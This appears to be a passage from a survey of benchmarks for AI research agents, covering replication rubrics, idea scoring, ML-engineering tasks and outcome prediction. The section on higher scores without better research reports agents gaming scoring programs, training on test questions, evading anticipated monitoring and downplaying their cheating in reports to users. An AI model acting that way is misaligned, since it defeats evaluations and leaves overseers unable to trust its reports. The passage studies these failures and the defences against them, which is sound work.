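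How much this matters depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to check whether *Skip What You Know* works as described, the agent should use the paper's rule for choosing which emails to remove. If it is meant to measure research skill, an agent that finds a simpler rule with the same effect has arguably done better than one that copied the original. Wu and colleagues reduce the problem by having an expert list acceptable alternative methods before writing the criteria, but the expert may not think of them all.

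*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) scores agents without a rubric. Agents receive the raw data from 20 biology studies and must produce 138 files, such as tables of which genes are more active in diseased cells. A program compares each file with the published one, and a model only labels the reasons for failure afterwards. Because a valid analysis by another method could give different numbers, the instructions specify which tools, settings and comparisons to use. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a plan, but not whether it can make one.

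For a typical file, the program multiplies separate scores for having the right rows, columns and values. If these are 0.93, 1 and 0.85, the product is 0.79 and the file fails, because the pass mark is 0.80. A task's score is the share of its files that pass. In August 2026, Koch and colleagues reported a best score of 0.48, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon leads the current leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), with 0.523.

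These figures may be too low. To choose the pass mark, biologists rated 25 files on whether they preserved the main meaning of the original. The pass mark was set at 0.80, the average score of the files they considered good enough. Some of those files, perhaps about half, must have scored below that average and would fail despite the experts' approval. The program is also strict about format. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks but laid out some files wrongly in three of them, which helped lower its result to 0.41. A model judge might have overlooked the layout, but it might also have overlooked a real mistake.

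### The labour of writing rubrics

Writing the rubrics was the slowest part of building PaperBench. Each rubric took several weeks: two engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the replicated paper's authors corrected it. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. They found it difficult to train other people to write good enough rubrics, and the models of the time could not produce reliable ones even with careful prompting. PaperBenchX needed about ten hours of expert work per task, including software setup, but each task covers one experiment instead of a whole paper.

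The effort is worthwhile only if many people reuse the rubrics, and each use costs money. Running o1 on one PaperBench paper for 12 hours cost about $400 in 2025. In 2026, grading one agent's attempts at all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, which Chen and colleagues say limits how often anyone can repeat the test. Other groups have still built rubrics on a similar scale. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) uses 3,128 checkpoints to give partial credit on 39 replications in the social and behavioural sciences, in which the agent is not given the new data.

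#### Having a model write the rubric

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had a model write the rubrics for Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task hides one figure from a paper. The agent has one hour, using a seventh of a graphics processor, to recreate the figure, or a faithful smaller version if the full experiment would take too long.

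Claude Opus 4.7 writes each rubric without seeing the hidden figure, so that the criteria concentrate on the scientific claim rather than details such as the range of the axes. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, then acts as the judge. It does see the original figure, and has ten minutes to inspect the agent's work and rerun code if necessary. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
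- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed its instructions and avoided cheating.

The final score is the plain average. Suppose an agent recreates the experiment with mislabelled emails on a small sample. It builds the comparison carefully and reports it honestly, but finds that the filter does better rather than worse. It might receive 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.64. That score fairly rewards good scientific practice, and an honest failure to replicate is useful to know about. But readers can't tell from the average whether the finding held up, and a sloppier attempt that happened to produce the right curve could score the same.

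Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 to do the programming. On 68 tasks from papers outside its training set, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. A model trained on a judge's scores may learn what the judge rewards instead of how to replicate papers, so Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday and had 20 researchers provide 117 rankings of attempts. These 20 researchers also preferred Faraday on attempts where the judge had scored it higher. This is some reassurance, but it provides little evidence about attempts where the judge hadn't scored Faraday higher.

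### Scoring ideas without a paper to follow

A replication rubric can draw its criteria from the paper being replicated, but a rubric for new ideas has to use general qualities such as originality and feasibility, which leave more to the judge's discretion.

*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rubric to compare two ways of preparing a model to propose an idea. In the static setting, the model receives the titles and abstracts of papers the researchers chose. In the active setting, it receives only the name of a narrow research area and can make up to ten calls to a tool that searches for and fetches papers. In both settings, it writes its idea in one paragraph of 80 to 150 words. The main results cover 28 models and 40 research areas in computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine, with three ideas per model in each area and setting.

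Three open models score every idea from 1 to 10 on five qualities. Before they do so, a program searches for earlier papers on the same idea, and the judges have to defend their originality scores against what it finds. This guards against the missed sources that Gupta and Pruthi found in human ratings, though a poor search can still overlook one. For each quality, Mo and colleagues drop the highest of the three scores and average the other two, so one enthusiastic judge can't lift an idea. The total is

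(2 × originality + 1.5 × impact + feasibility + 0.5 × clarity + 0.5 × specificity) / 5.5

An idea with scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, in that order, gets 34/5.5, or about 6.2. Originality has the largest weight, equal to the combined weight of feasibility, clarity and specificity.

Searching raised the strongest models' scores by more than a point and lowered the weakest models' scores. The eight strongest models differed by at most 0.39 points when they all read the same list, and by up to 1.39 points when they searched for themselves. The usual design, with a supplied reading list, may therefore hide real differences between good models.

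The improvement came from higher scores for feasibility, clarity and specificity. Originality changed by −0.14 points, which could be due to chance. So a model that searches seems to write a better-grounded proposal, but not a more original one, and the total score alone would not show this. The active setting tests both what a model chooses to read and whether it can operate the search tool correctly over several turns, so some of the weak models may have had trouble with the tool rather than the ideas.

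To check the scoring, Mo and colleagues rewrote landmark papers as short proposals. These proposals scored 1.0 to 2.2 points above the models' average in the active setting. The judges' high ratings for important ideas are reassuring, but the judges may have recognised some of the ideas.

### Asking what would prove the idea wrong

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, give the judge something more definite to assess by changing what a proposal must contain. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, shows a model four related papers that leave a question unsettled. The model has to fill in six fields, one of which is a result that would refute its hypothesis. A proposal in the area of *Skip What You Know* might read:

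| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | Earlier papers remove easy examples only from correctly labelled data |
| Hypothesis | Removing them does harm when many labels are wrong, because the wrong labels remain |
| Minimal test | Mislabel a fifth of the emails and train the same small model with and without the filter |
| Decisive measure | Accuracy on new, correctly labelled emails |
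| Supporting result | The filter lowers accuracy by at least three points |
| Falsifying result | The filter leaves accuracy unchanged or raises it |

Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, which gave 1,200 pairs to compare. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not know which model had written which proposal. Its rubric covered grounding in the papers, a specific hypothesis, a small and feasible test, a decisive measure, and falsifiability. Small tests that could settle the question did better than grand, vague ones. The judge gave one overall verdict on each pair, then another with the order reversed, and the verdict counted only if it chose the same proposal both times. Wang and colleagues separately reported the 250 pairs in which the judge changed its choice or declared a tie.

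GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The order stayed the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pairs. Three people who judged 90 of the pairs also strongly favoured the top two models, though they saw little difference between the top two or between the bottom two.

Despite the benchmark's name, falsifiability hardly affected the ranking. In a closer look at 180 judgements, the judge saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and that difference alone decided just one. The size and feasibility of the test mattered more. When the researchers put an obvious defect into the falsifying result, the intact proposal won all 40 comparisons, so the judge was not ignoring the field. All four models could apparently write an acceptable falsifying result, so the requirement worked as a minimum standard rather than a way to rank them.

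The format does avoid an unfairness of tests based on hidden papers, which is that the result can depend on which paper is chosen. In one example, about answering questions on long documents, GLM-5's idea was preferred to GPT-5.2's when both were compared with one later paper, but GPT-5.2's was preferred when the researchers chose a different one. Lit2Test has no such answer key, but nobody runs the proposed tests, so the proposal about mislabelled emails would receive the same verdict whether the filter lowered accuracy by nine points or raised it.

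## Scores from running the work: machine-learning engineering and open research problems

To find out whether the filter in *Skip What You Know* lowers accuracy on mislabelled emails, someone has to train the model with and without it. Some benchmarks take their scores from runs like these. A program that finishes sooner than another, or a model that sorts more new emails correctly, is better in that respect regardless of any judge's opinion.

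Measuring performance also lets a benchmark credit an agent for beating every existing solution, as when it makes a program run faster than anyone else has. Replication tasks don't allow this, because an agent can at best match the paper. Many research goals involve improving something measurable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives the examples of speeding up a program, making a material conduct better and reducing the errors of a numerical method.

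### Agents against experts and Kaggle competitors

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI engineering tasks under the same conditions. The tasks included speeding up a training script, repairing a model with damaged internal data, and writing a faster kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. Each person or agent received a working but poor solution, a machine with one to six powerful graphics processors, and a way to check their score. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong reference solution. Scores could go above 1.

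Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so the tasks were hard but possible. The agents, which ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better or worse than the experts depending on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
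| 8 hours | The experts narrowly led |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Only the best of several attempts counted. This favored the agents, which produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and both models wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried. Agents can work this way because they can use the measured score to discard failed attempts without human help.

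Wijk and colleagues warned that their tasks were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback. Their comparison is now out of date, since much stronger models have replaced both models they tested. In 2025 METR added the seven tasks to a larger suite, which it uses to estimate the length of software tasks a model can complete alone.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent trains a model and submits predictions, and it wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the contest's leaderboard. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. The best system in the original study, o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the contests.

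The agent in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 70.7% of MLE-bench contests when given 24 hours for each, and in 76.0% when given 48, a gain equivalent to four contests. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose problems and the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the code, so stronger models could probably do better. On MLE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset, the scores in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) range from 80.7 to 90.3.

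A medal is less impressive than it sounds, because the human competitors worked with the tools of their day and many winners later published their methods. Counting medals also hides differences between good systems, since a gold counts the same as a bronze. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) shows the effect of a similar cut-off on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests. The contest scores separated the top ten systems, but all ten tied when Dong and colleagues regraded the runs against the median human, with no credit for exceeding that level. Nearly half the runs had exceeded it.

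When a benchmark becomes saturated, designers usually build a harder one. Dong and colleagues argue that raising the pass mark on the same tasks only postpones the problem, and that designers should give graded credit instead.

### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI uses five tests to judge how far its models could help build their successors. It introduced them with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and used them again for GPT-6 Astra in September.

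| Test | Task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Bugs resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a correct, fast kernel for OpenAI's own hardware | Speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target level as fast as possible | Training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a partly trained model within five hours | Progress towards a professionally finished version |
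| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 Kaggle-style problems | Rank among other AI solutions |

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, below OpenAI's indicative level for "High". OpenAI expects improvements in research ability to appear early in debugging, because it mostly requires searching through large amounts of information rather than building anything new. A good score is therefore better seen as an early warning than as proof that a model can do research.

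In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes a kernel for hardware that OpenAI designed for its own use, so the agent is less likely to have read a solution during training. The kernel has to pass correctness tests before its speed counts. OpenAI reports that Astra performed strongly.

#### NanoGPT

On the NanoGPT test, the agent has one graphics processor and a training script. If the original script takes time t_baseline to reach the target and the agent's version takes t_trial, then

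reward = (t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

A script slower than the baseline gets 0, and only a script that took no time would get 1. If ordinary training on the emails took 100 minutes and the filter in *Skip What You Know* cut this to 60, the reward would be (100 − 60) / 100 = 0.40. The best human solution OpenAI knows of for its own task scores 72.38%, equivalent to cutting 100 minutes to about 28, or running 3.6 times as fast.

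Under this formula, each further gain adds less to the score. Doubling the speed of the original script adds 0.5, doubling it again adds 0.25, and a third doubling adds 0.125. Two excellent scripts can therefore have similar scores even if one is much faster. Dong and colleagues recommend a score based on the logarithm of the ratio between a result and its reference, so that each doubling would add the same amount. They also want designers to record the date of their reference points, because a "strong human solution" from 2024 may look ordinary by 2026.

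Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. But programmers compete publicly to train NanoGPT quickly and share their code, so some of an agent's speed may come from tricks it has read about. OpenAI also cautions that the task is small and doesn't show that a model could design and operate the huge training run behind a leading model.

#### PostTrainBench Lite

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In the second, called post-training, it learns to follow instructions and answer questions. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent a small base model, one graphics processor, internet access and five hours to post-train it. The agent chooses the training data and method and tries to raise the model's score on a test of mathematics, programming or software tool use. The benchmark pairs each of three base models with each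 of four tests, which makes 12 combinations. The full PostTrainBench allows ten hours.

If S_base is the base model's test score, S_trial is its score after the agent's training and S_instruct is the score of a reference version that has already learnt to follow instructions, then

reward = (S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base)

and OpenAI limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the base model answers 20% of the questions correctly, the reference version answers 70%, and the agent gets the base model to 55%. The reward is (55 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.7. If the agent reached 80%, the formula would give 1.2, but the limit would reduce this to 1. An agent that beat the professionals would look the same as one that equalled them, which is the kind of cap that Dong and colleagues criticise.

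In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra chose training data and managed their time better than GPT-5.5. But they often reverted to a few strategies and could not reliably plan the whole post-training process for different models and goals. The models in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* scored only in the 30s and 40s on PostTrainBench, so it appears to leave more room for improvement than MLE-bench Lite.

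#### MLE-Bench Revised

OpenAI kept the most informative contests from the original MLE-bench and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, which makes contamination less likely. One of the new problems is the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a biology contest. OpenAI also stopped using medals to score agents. It ran a model with extra computing power to produce a collection of good solutions to each problem, and it now scores an agent by the percentage of them that it beats. An agent that beats 130 out of 200 solutions, for example, scores 65%.

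This distinguishes between good agents more finely than a medal does, but it no longer compares them with people. The agent can also submit up to three solutions and see how each scores on the hidden test data, which lets it benefit a little from luck. If three equally good solutions have test scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the three will look about 0.4 points better than it is.

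OpenAI says the new version is closer to saturation than the original but gives more useful information. Both can be true if average scores are high but the differences between models are real.

### Higher scores without better research

Measurement takes a judge's taste out of the score, but an agent can still raise the score in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. It might exploit a weakness in the scoring program instead of doing the task. On PostTrainBench Lite, an agent could also train its model on the test questions, which would raise the score without making the model better at mathematics. OpenAI has a model judge look for such training and gives zero to any attempt the judge classifies as cheating, so even a benchmark based on measurement can depend on a judge.

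When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, the model cheated at an unusually high rate. The estimate of its ability depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts that METR did not consider the result robust. METR had to use other evidence, including incident reports from OpenAI, to judge that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI thinks the cheating may come partly from training the model to be persistent, since a persistent model may keep trying to complete a task by means that the rules forbid.

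The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked at cheating more directly with ImpossibleMLEBench, which gave models machine-learning tasks and told them to aim for scores that nobody could honestly achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of anticipating how evaluators might monitor it, and sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. Its messages to the user often downplayed or omitted its cheating, although it described the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning. Researchers therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of how it got a good score. The test doesn't show how often a model would cheat on an ordinary task, because impossible targets put unusual pressure on it.

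Designers can make cheating harder by keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, does this with an isolated verifier. Task design is easy to get wrong. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports problems with nearly all the public tasks used to train its model, including agents that gamed the scoring and instructions that left out necessary details.

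Faulty scoring programs can also reject correct work, as CORE-Bench's did. The *K2-Horizon* team became suspicious of tasks that agents failed in all four attempts, because faulty tasks can look like the hard ones that designers want. If the reference solution and the scoring program contain the same mistake, the reference passes and every correct answer fails. The team trusts a result of four failures only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

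#### Lucky gains

A measured score also contains random error. If a model sorts 84% of 1,000 new emails correctly, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If an agent then changes the training script and accuracy rises to 84.5%, that is little evidence that the change helped. If it tries 20 useless changes whose errors are independent, the best will appear to raise accuracy by about two points.

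*RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into improvement tasks for agents, shows that this happens often. In 139 sessions with the necessary records, 44% of the gains that Claude Opus 5 accepted were smaller than the standard error of the new score, compared with 73% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This comparison is only a rough check on whether each gain was real, because two versions scored on the same data tend to share some of their random error, which can make a small gain more reliable than it looks. Still, the agents accepted many improvements on weak evidence. Rerunning the final version on fresh data would remove most of the apparent improvement that is due to chance, but it would require more computing.

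#### Tuning known methods

An agent can improve its score reliably and without cheating, yet contribute no new idea. In the *Pro² Agent* experiments, better scores were associated with recovering techniques that Kaggle competitors already knew. An agent can also improve a model by making it larger, giving it more data or trying hundreds of settings.

*Scientist World* (2026) tries to rule out easier ways of raising the score by restricting what the agent may change in many of its 1,000 research tasks. One task asks for higher accuracy at recognising images, with the model's size, earlier training and data all fixed, so any gain has to come from the method. The agent might still find a suitable method in a paper from another field, but this is a limited objection because much published AI research also combines known methods. It matters when the score is used as evidence of originality. It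 matters much less when the score is used to estimate how fast AI could speed up AI development, since a faster training script saves the same amount of time wherever the idea came from.

### Why one benchmark gives 86% and another 30%

In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat established expert solutions on 86% of the 100 problems in the REE benchmark. Three months earlier, the best model on Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5, had completed only 30% of its attempts at 70 scientific workflows. The first result alone might suggest that AI had overtaken expert researchers, while the second suggests that it still fails at most of their technical work.

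A team led by Stanford University researchers built Terminal-Bench-Science. Working scientists contributed the workflows, in fields from neuroscience to astronomy, and programs check the agent's output, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof. Each model attempted each workflow three times, so a score of 30% means 63 successes in 210 attempts.

Two other benchmarks help explain the difference because Opus 5.5 was tested on both. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has six tasks in building AI systems and compares the results with human-built systems. *OWE-Bench* covers software, physical engineering, scientific computing and machine learning.

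| Benchmark | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REE | Claude Opus 5.5 | Problems on which it beat an established expert solution | 86% |
| *Singularity-Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tasks on which it matched or beat a human-built system | 6 of 6 |
| *OWE-Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average score, with partial credit | 41.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5 | Attempts that completed the workflow | 30% |

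#### The newer model

Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. Two engineering benchmarks tested Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with the same scaffold, Claude Code. The newer model raised the score from 50.9% to 61.0% on *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), which tests computer-aided design, and from 40.8% to 50.6% on *PLE* (2026), which has 85 problems in physical engineering. Most of the gain on the design test came from one kind of task, working from engineering drawings, and Opus 5.5 itself graded part of *PLE*, so neither result is a perfect guide to scientific work.

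If Opus 5.5 gained the same ten points on Terminal-Bench-Science, it would reach about 40%. It might gain more, since the score there rose from 10.5% to 30% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Another jump of that size would bring it to about 50%, still far below 86%.

#### Partial and complete success

All-or-nothing scoring lowers results considerably, as it did on EXP-Bench. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Opus 5 at high effort passed 25.2% of the tasks but averaged 64.2% with partial credit on the same runs. The scoring method can also change which model ranks first. On the software tasks in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), also with Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks (37.8%), while GPT-5.5 had the highest score with partial credit (59.7%).

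An agent on Terminal-Bench-Science may therefore do most of a workflow correctly and receive no credit. A scientist might still save time by finishing the agent's work, but would first have to find out which part was wrong.

However, the 86% on REE also counts only successes and failures, with no partial credit, so the comparison depends on what each benchmark counts as a success. Suppose an expert's method sorts 84% of emails correctly and the agent's sorts 85%. If the agent only has to beat the expert, this is a success. On a scale that runs from the expert's result to a perfect score, the same agent would get about 6%, because it has covered one sixteenth of the distance. *OWE-Bench* has no pass mark and no model comes close to its ceilings, which helps to explain why Opus 5.5 scored only 41.6% there despite partial credit. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader, scored 54.6%.

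Problems with a continuous measure also suit the way agents work. An agent trying to reduce an error can often measure it after every change, keep the changes that help, and continue until its time runs out. In a workflow that is either right or wrong, a mistaken early assumption may produce a plausible result, and the agent then has no signal that it should try again.

#### The choice of tasks

Selection pushes the two scores in opposite directions. Terminal-Bench-Science received 920 task proposals, approved 464 and kept 70 of the 386 that were finished. One requirement was that leading systems could not already solve the task easily. Suppose a model always completes 60 out of 100 workflows, completes another 20 half the time and never completes the remaining 20. It would score 70%. Removing the 60 easy workflows would lower its score to 25%. The 30% result is therefore weak evidence of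 the share of ordinary scientific work that Opus 5 could do.

REE could only include problems with an established solution to beat and a way to measure which solution was better. Agents already did well under these conditions in 2024. Scores also depend on how hard the expert solution is to beat. It may be the product of years of competition, or the best of a few attempts at a problem that hardly anyone else has worked on.

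A similar test shows how much models have improved. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) took 20 tasks from machine-learning papers and gave agents 24 hours and one graphics processor to beat the best published results. The agents had no starting code, so they had to choose a method, write the program and train a model. They beat the published result on four tasks. The agents used models that were already old, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the tasks differ from REE's, so the rise from 20% on *AIRS-Bench* to 86% on REE does not measure progress on a single scale. But the high score on REE is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of problems, because Opus 5.5 also matched or beat the human-built systems on all six tasks in *Singularity-Bench*. It averaged 1.25 there, compared with 0.60 for the other ten agents.

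The newer model may account for 10 to 20 of the 56 points between the two results. Most of the rest probably comes from which tasks the designers kept and what they counted as success. The two scores are compatible. Opus 5.5 can often improve on an expert's solution when it has a clear measure of success, and its predecessor often failed to complete difficult workflows in which everything had to be right.

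### Questions with no number to improve

Every benchmark in this group needs a result that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that tests of narrow, verifiable tasks leave out open-ended research, where nobody has decided what a better answer would look like. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 suggests that this omission matters. The model led Terminal-Bench-Science, but Anthropic judged that it was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers.

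*Skip What You Know* contains both kinds of work. An agent told to reduce training time without losing accuracy would have a good reason to invent the filter, which scores 0.40 under the NanoGPT formula, but no reason to mislabel a fifth of the emails and rerun the comparison. That experiment takes extra time, improves nothing and makes the agent's method look worse. Yet it produced the paper's more important finding, because other people can learn from it when not to use the filter.

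Benchmark designers can score more than accuracy or speed. Some tasks in *Scientist World* also reward robustness, meaning how well a method holds up when conditions change. A task that scored the filter on both clean and mislabelled emails would give an agent a reason to find the weakness. But the designer would first have to suspect that wrong labels might be a problem, and that suspicion was the researchers' main contribution.

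## Predicting results before an experiment is run

In an outcome-prediction test, an agent has to predict the result of an experiment without running anything, whereas on MLE-bench it can try an idea and look at the score. A program can usually grade the prediction.

These tests can be graded objectively with only an answer key, because somebody has already run the experiments and measured the results. The ability to predict results would also be useful in itself, because a model can write an idea in seconds but testing it may take hours or weeks of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that a researcher who can predict a result can save the computing for experiments whose outcome is uncertain.

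Researchers have used "taste" both for predicting an empirical result, such as which method is more accurate, and for predicting a paper's reception, such as how many citations it will receive. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, since a paper with wrong results can still be widely cited.

### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set the task of reading descriptions of two competing methods and picking the one that performed better. They used a language model to extract the goal, methods and results from papers at leading AI conferences. They paired methods only if the same paper had compared them, because results from different papers may reflect different data or settings. They counted the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and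 pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

A paper usually describes its own method in more detail than competing methods, which could reveal the winner. Wen and colleagues therefore summarised each competing method from the paper that introduced it, leaving out any results. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was reading a measure the wrong way round, such as counting a higher error rate as a win. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

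This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. In every test pair, at least one method had appeared after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the 6,000 training pairs, and gave it a search agent that found and summarised related papers from before the cut-off. They presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the right method both times.

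| Predictor | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search, not fine-tuned | 1,585 test pairs | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, fine-tuned | 1,585 test pairs | 77.0% |
| Majority of five experts | 45 pairs in language processing | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, fine-tuned | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with search, fine-tuned | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

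OpenAI's o3 and the other models without fine-tuning also scored around 50% or lower, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is a little unfair, because separate random guesses for each order would both be right in only 25% of pairs. A model that scores 52% may have some ability to compare the methods but be influenced by their order. For example, if it chose the same method in both orders for 70% of pairs, it would be right in about 74% of those. Some of the rise to 77% may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

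The study also gives only limited evidence that the system predicts better than experts. The 25 experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and their majority choice was correct for 22 of the 45 pairs, compared with 29 for the system. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy is about 50% to 78%, so its lead could be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that experts find this task very difficult.

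The unpublished ideas came from the project in which researchers carried out human and AI proposals, so no model could have had access to the results. The system predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. How much the result shows also depends on how often the new ideas failed. If the existing method won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always choosing it would have been equally accurate.

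A model could also score well by preferring whichever idea sounds more impressive. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, accuracy held up. Accuracy also hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, though the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. They then had a language model suggest other possible cues, such as more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5% when it did not. The system therefore seems to rely partly on such cues.

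### A larger set of pairs from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Each question compares two methods on one benchmark, so a method that is good at translation but poor at summarising can win one comparison and lose another. The drawback is that the study compares results from different papers, which the earlier study avoided.

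After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 77.1% of the 869 test pairs right, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without fine-tuning. A pair counted as right only if the model answered correctly in both orders. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, the two models scored about the same, with 45.7% for Qwen3-8B and 46.0% for GPT-5. Fine-tuning still helped Qwen3-8B a great deal on these pairs, since it scored no more than 12.6% without it.

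The newer set included close contests that the main set had left out. This may explain why GPT-5 also did worse, but it does not explain why the small model's score fell about twice as far. In the main set, the training and test methods came from the same leaderboards and the same years, so the model could learn what tends to win on each leaderboard. Some of what it learned does seem to generalize, because another version scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. That version sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

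### Missing failures and leaked answers

Both datasets come from published results, and researchers often don't publish ideas that failed. Suppose ten teams try to speed up training by filtering out easy examples. Nine get poor results and don't publish them, while the tenth publishes a success. A model trained on the literature will predict that such filters work, and a test based on the same literature will count that prediction as correct. This bias could explain the lower accuracy on unpublished ideas (63.6% rather than 77%), although 33 pairs are too few to establish the cause.

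One remedy is to run every idea and keep all the results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for eight Kaggle contests. To get a mixture of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the changes to be plausible but lower the score. Five models that had not been fine-tuned for the task then read the existing code and each change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers the 269 changes with usable results and predictions.

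| Model | Correct direction | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the real outcomes account for. A slope below 1 means the model underestimated large changes. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2 standard deviations.

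The models could not have remembered these results, because nobody had run the experiments before, but they may have read published solutions to these old contests. Opus 5.5's R² varied from 0.94 on a contest about toxic comments to 0.39 on one about dog breeds. Mixing helpful and harmful changes probably made it easier to predict whether a change would raise or lower the score, since a change designed to lower it may be recognizable. An agent choosing among its own attempts to improve a program would find this prediction harder.

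Jaffe and Sherburn used private tasks they had written themselves. They collected 1,173 experiments that models and human researchers had proposed while working on four of these tasks. The predictor saw the earlier experiments from the same attempt, with their scores, and predicted the next score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt, and capped very large errors.

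Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even an ideal predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because training involves randomness. The best models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, which puts their error at around 0.41. Without an estimate of the best possible score, it is hard to know how much room for improvement a score such as 77% leaves.

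Leaked answers are also a problem for the older pairs. The 2024 cut-off kept the results out of GPT-4.1's training data, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them.

### What 77% accuracy buys

Suppose a team has 100 pairs of ideas for improving the email classifier and can test only one idea from each pair. Each idea has a 20% chance of beating ordinary training, independently of the other. On average, both ideas work in 4 pairs, exactly one works in 32, and neither works in 64.

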